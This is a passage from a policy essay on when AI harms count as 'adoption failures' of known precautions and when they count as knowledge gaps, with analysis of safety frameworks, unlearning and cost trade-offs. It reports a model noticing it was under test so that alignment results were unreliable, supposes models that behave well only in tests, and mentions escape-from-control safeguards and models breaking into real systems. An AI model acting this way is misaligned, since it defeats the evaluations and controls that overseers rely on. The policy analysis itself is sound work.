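A defender of the strong version has a good reply, which is that an industry can't always keep the rules unwritten, because a legislature can write them, as Congress did for steamboats in 1852. This reply is weaker for frontier AI, because much of the expertise is inside the companies and California's law lets them choose their own precautions.

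The other reply is that the weak version also creates a bad incentive, because it gives developers the same reason to write less down that negligence law does. This is true, so neither version rewards candour by itself. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep certain records, and investigators can count a suspicious lack of records against the company.

Companies may also have their own reasons to document their practices. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation can cut a developer's costs and give it a competitive advantage. If that advantage were large, though, the frameworks would probably be less vague. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argues that leading firms' practices are likely to become the benchmark for the rest of the industry. Under the weak version, a leading firm that publishes a precise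 precaution makes it harder for competitors to claim that nobody could have taken it. Under the strong version, the policy binds only the firm that published it, so that firm risks blame that its competitors avoid.

### The case for waiting

The first argument for waiting is that blame without a standard is arbitrary. Company rankings give this some support. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The two projects measured different things, since AI Lab Watch also looked beyond the published frameworks. But a critic of Meta can cite AI Lab Watch, a defender can cite Stelling and colleagues, and there is no agreed standard for deciding which is the better measure of safety.

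The scorers' disagreement matters less for a narrower charge. Both groups could probably agree on whether Meta's framework mentions internal auditors (it doesn't). An adoption failure is a similarly narrow charge, because it concerns one harm and one missing precaution. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call a whole company or industry an adoption failure, but the label can still apply to a specific lapse.

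The second argument is that early codes can lock in weak methods. This happened in older industries, as with the Northridge connection and the advice on beta-blockers before surgery, and it could easily have happened in AI. Suppose that in 2024 a government had required developers of open models to remove dangerous biological knowledge by machine unlearning. According to Bengio and colleagues, even the best such methods withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. In a 2025 study, filtering the same kind of knowledge out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant as methods applied after training did. A developer that followed such a rule would have been officially certified for using the weaker method.

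Required tests could go out of date in the same way. When the testing company Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. If a law had required this test, Anthropic could still have complied by having it run.

Rule-makers can reduce the danger by requiring a result instead of a technique and by revising the rules often, but both approaches have drawbacks. Europe's requirement to use "state of the art" methods won't go out of date, but it is hard to enforce while experts disagree about what the term means. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus (2025)* proposes a gradual approach. Companies would first agree, through the Frontier Model Forum, on which capabilities should serve as early warnings, and standards bodies would then take over. This would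 keep weak methods out of law for longer, but it would also let the companies make the first decisions.

Critics of early codes also worry that they reward paperwork, as with the perfunctory steamboat inspections under the 1838 Act. There are examples in AI too. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 of Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria. These companies may have better ideas, but may also promise more because they face less pressure to follow through.

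These are strong reasons not to write a detailed code too soon, but they justify withholding the label only if one also accepts the strong version. Someone who accepts both is in the awkward position of holding that developers are free of blame for as long as the field stays immature, because it is too early to write a code and nobody can be at fault without one. On the weak version, a government can hold off on writing a code for testing misalignment and still blame a company that connected a dangerous test to the internet.

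The third argument is that money and people may move from research to enforcement before there is enough to enforce. This is hard to check because the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, but the worry is reasonable. If nobody knows whether a test works, an inspector can confirm only that the company ran it. Few people can design good tests for dangerous capabilities, and a regulator that hires them to inspect companies takes them away from designing better tests.

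Older industries give some reason to doubt that enforcement and research must compete. The Franklin Institute's boiler experiments and the research after Northridge both gave rule-makers better information. Enforcement can also give researchers data they need, which is partly why Bengio and colleagues want governments to make developers report more about incidents. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest where the precaution itself is unproven, and weak where an inspector only has to check that a test computer is offline.

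### Using the label for some components only

A middle position is to use the label for the parts of AI safety where good precautions exist and withhold it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues lend this some support. They describe the science of preventing image-based abuse as "comparatively mature", with adoption and standardisation among the main obstacles, but they write that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability. The table applies this position to several components, but its verdicts are starting points because an investigator still has to look at the particular harm.

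| Component | State of the precautions | Likely label for a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to make fake nude images, on a company's own service | Many companies already do this | Adoption failure |
| Limiting what an AI agent can delete or change | An old principle in computer security | Adoption failure |
| Marking images and video as AI-generated | Methods exist, but people can remove the marks | Adoption failure only if the mark would probably have survived and helped |
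| Risk officers and internal auditors | Long established elsewhere; their effect on AI harms is unmeasured | Adoption failure only with evidence that they would have changed the decision |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from an open model for good | Attackers can undo the best unlearning methods | Knowledge gap, unless publishing the weights was inexcusable |
| Stopping a capable model from escaping human control | Companies mostly describe research plans; the median score for such safeguards is 6% | Knowledge gap, unless a simple barrier would have been enough |

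One problem with this position is that the components depend on each other. A risk officer can't enforce a limit on a risk that nobody knows how to measure. The officer could still refuse to approve a release until someone had measured the risk, but for some risks that might mean refusing every release.

A more serious problem is that people can change the verdict by describing the failure differently. After an accident, a developer can truthfully say that nobody knows how to make a model reliably cautious, which suggests a knowledge gap, while a critic can say that the developer should have kept the model offline. To avoid favouring the developer, an investigator should consider every precaution that would have prevented the harm, including simple ones.

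Taken too far, this approach favours the critic, because a developer can always prevent harm from a model by not releasing it, and every harm would then count as an adoption failure. Weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, as under question 5, avoids this result. Withholding a useful model from millions of people because it might sometimes give bad advice is a large burden relative to the harm prevented. A month's delay to investigate credible signs that a model could help someone start a pandemic is a small one. The middle position does not settle the hard cases between these.

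### What each mistake costs

If officials treat a knowledge gap as an adoption failure, they may force companies to take a precaution that does nothing or makes matters worse. The public may also feel safer than it is, and companies have a reason to hide failures they could not have prevented if they expect to be blamed for them. The opposite mistake leaves researchers studying a problem that others have already solved while people continue to get hurt, and a company can look responsible by funding that research.

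Whether fake nude images are treated as an adoption failure can make a large difference to how well the response works. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in a single year. If most of the images came from commercial services without ordinary safeguards, enforcement could prevent many such images now, and waiting years for more research would prolong the harm. But penalties for those services would achieve little if most came from open models on people's own computers, and research on safer open models would then matter more.

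A simple calculation can help when the label is uncertain. Suppose that a type of harm affects 100 people a year and that the right response would protect 60 of them. (All the figures here are invented.)

- Officials wrongly call it a knowledge gap, and it takes three years of research to discover that the existing precaution works. In that time 180 people suffer harm that enforcement would have prevented.
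- Officials wrongly call it an adoption failure and enforce a useless precaution. They notice after one year, so the research that was needed starts a year late, and 60 people suffer harm that it would have prevented.

Enforcement is then the better choice if the chance that this is an adoption failure is above 60 / (60 + 180), or 25%. Officials can therefore have good reason to enforce even if they think an adoption failure is somewhat less likely than not.

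The answer changes if a useless precaution takes longer to expose. Suppose companies must use a training method that makes models behave well only in tests, and nobody notices for nine years. The second mistake then harms 540 people instead of 60, and enforcement is the better choice only if the chance of an adoption failure is above 75%. This is a reason to apply the label more readily to common harms, where officials can soon see whether enforcement is working, than to risks they can measure only through tests.

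Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove useless but waiting for clear evidence can leave a risk neglected. They recommend more transparency and early assessment of risks. In the example, if incident reports exposed the useless training method after one year instead of nine, the chance needed to justify enforcement would fall from 75% back to 25%. Reports help less with a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no cases to count. Officials have to rely on near misses, such as the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real systems without causing a disaster.
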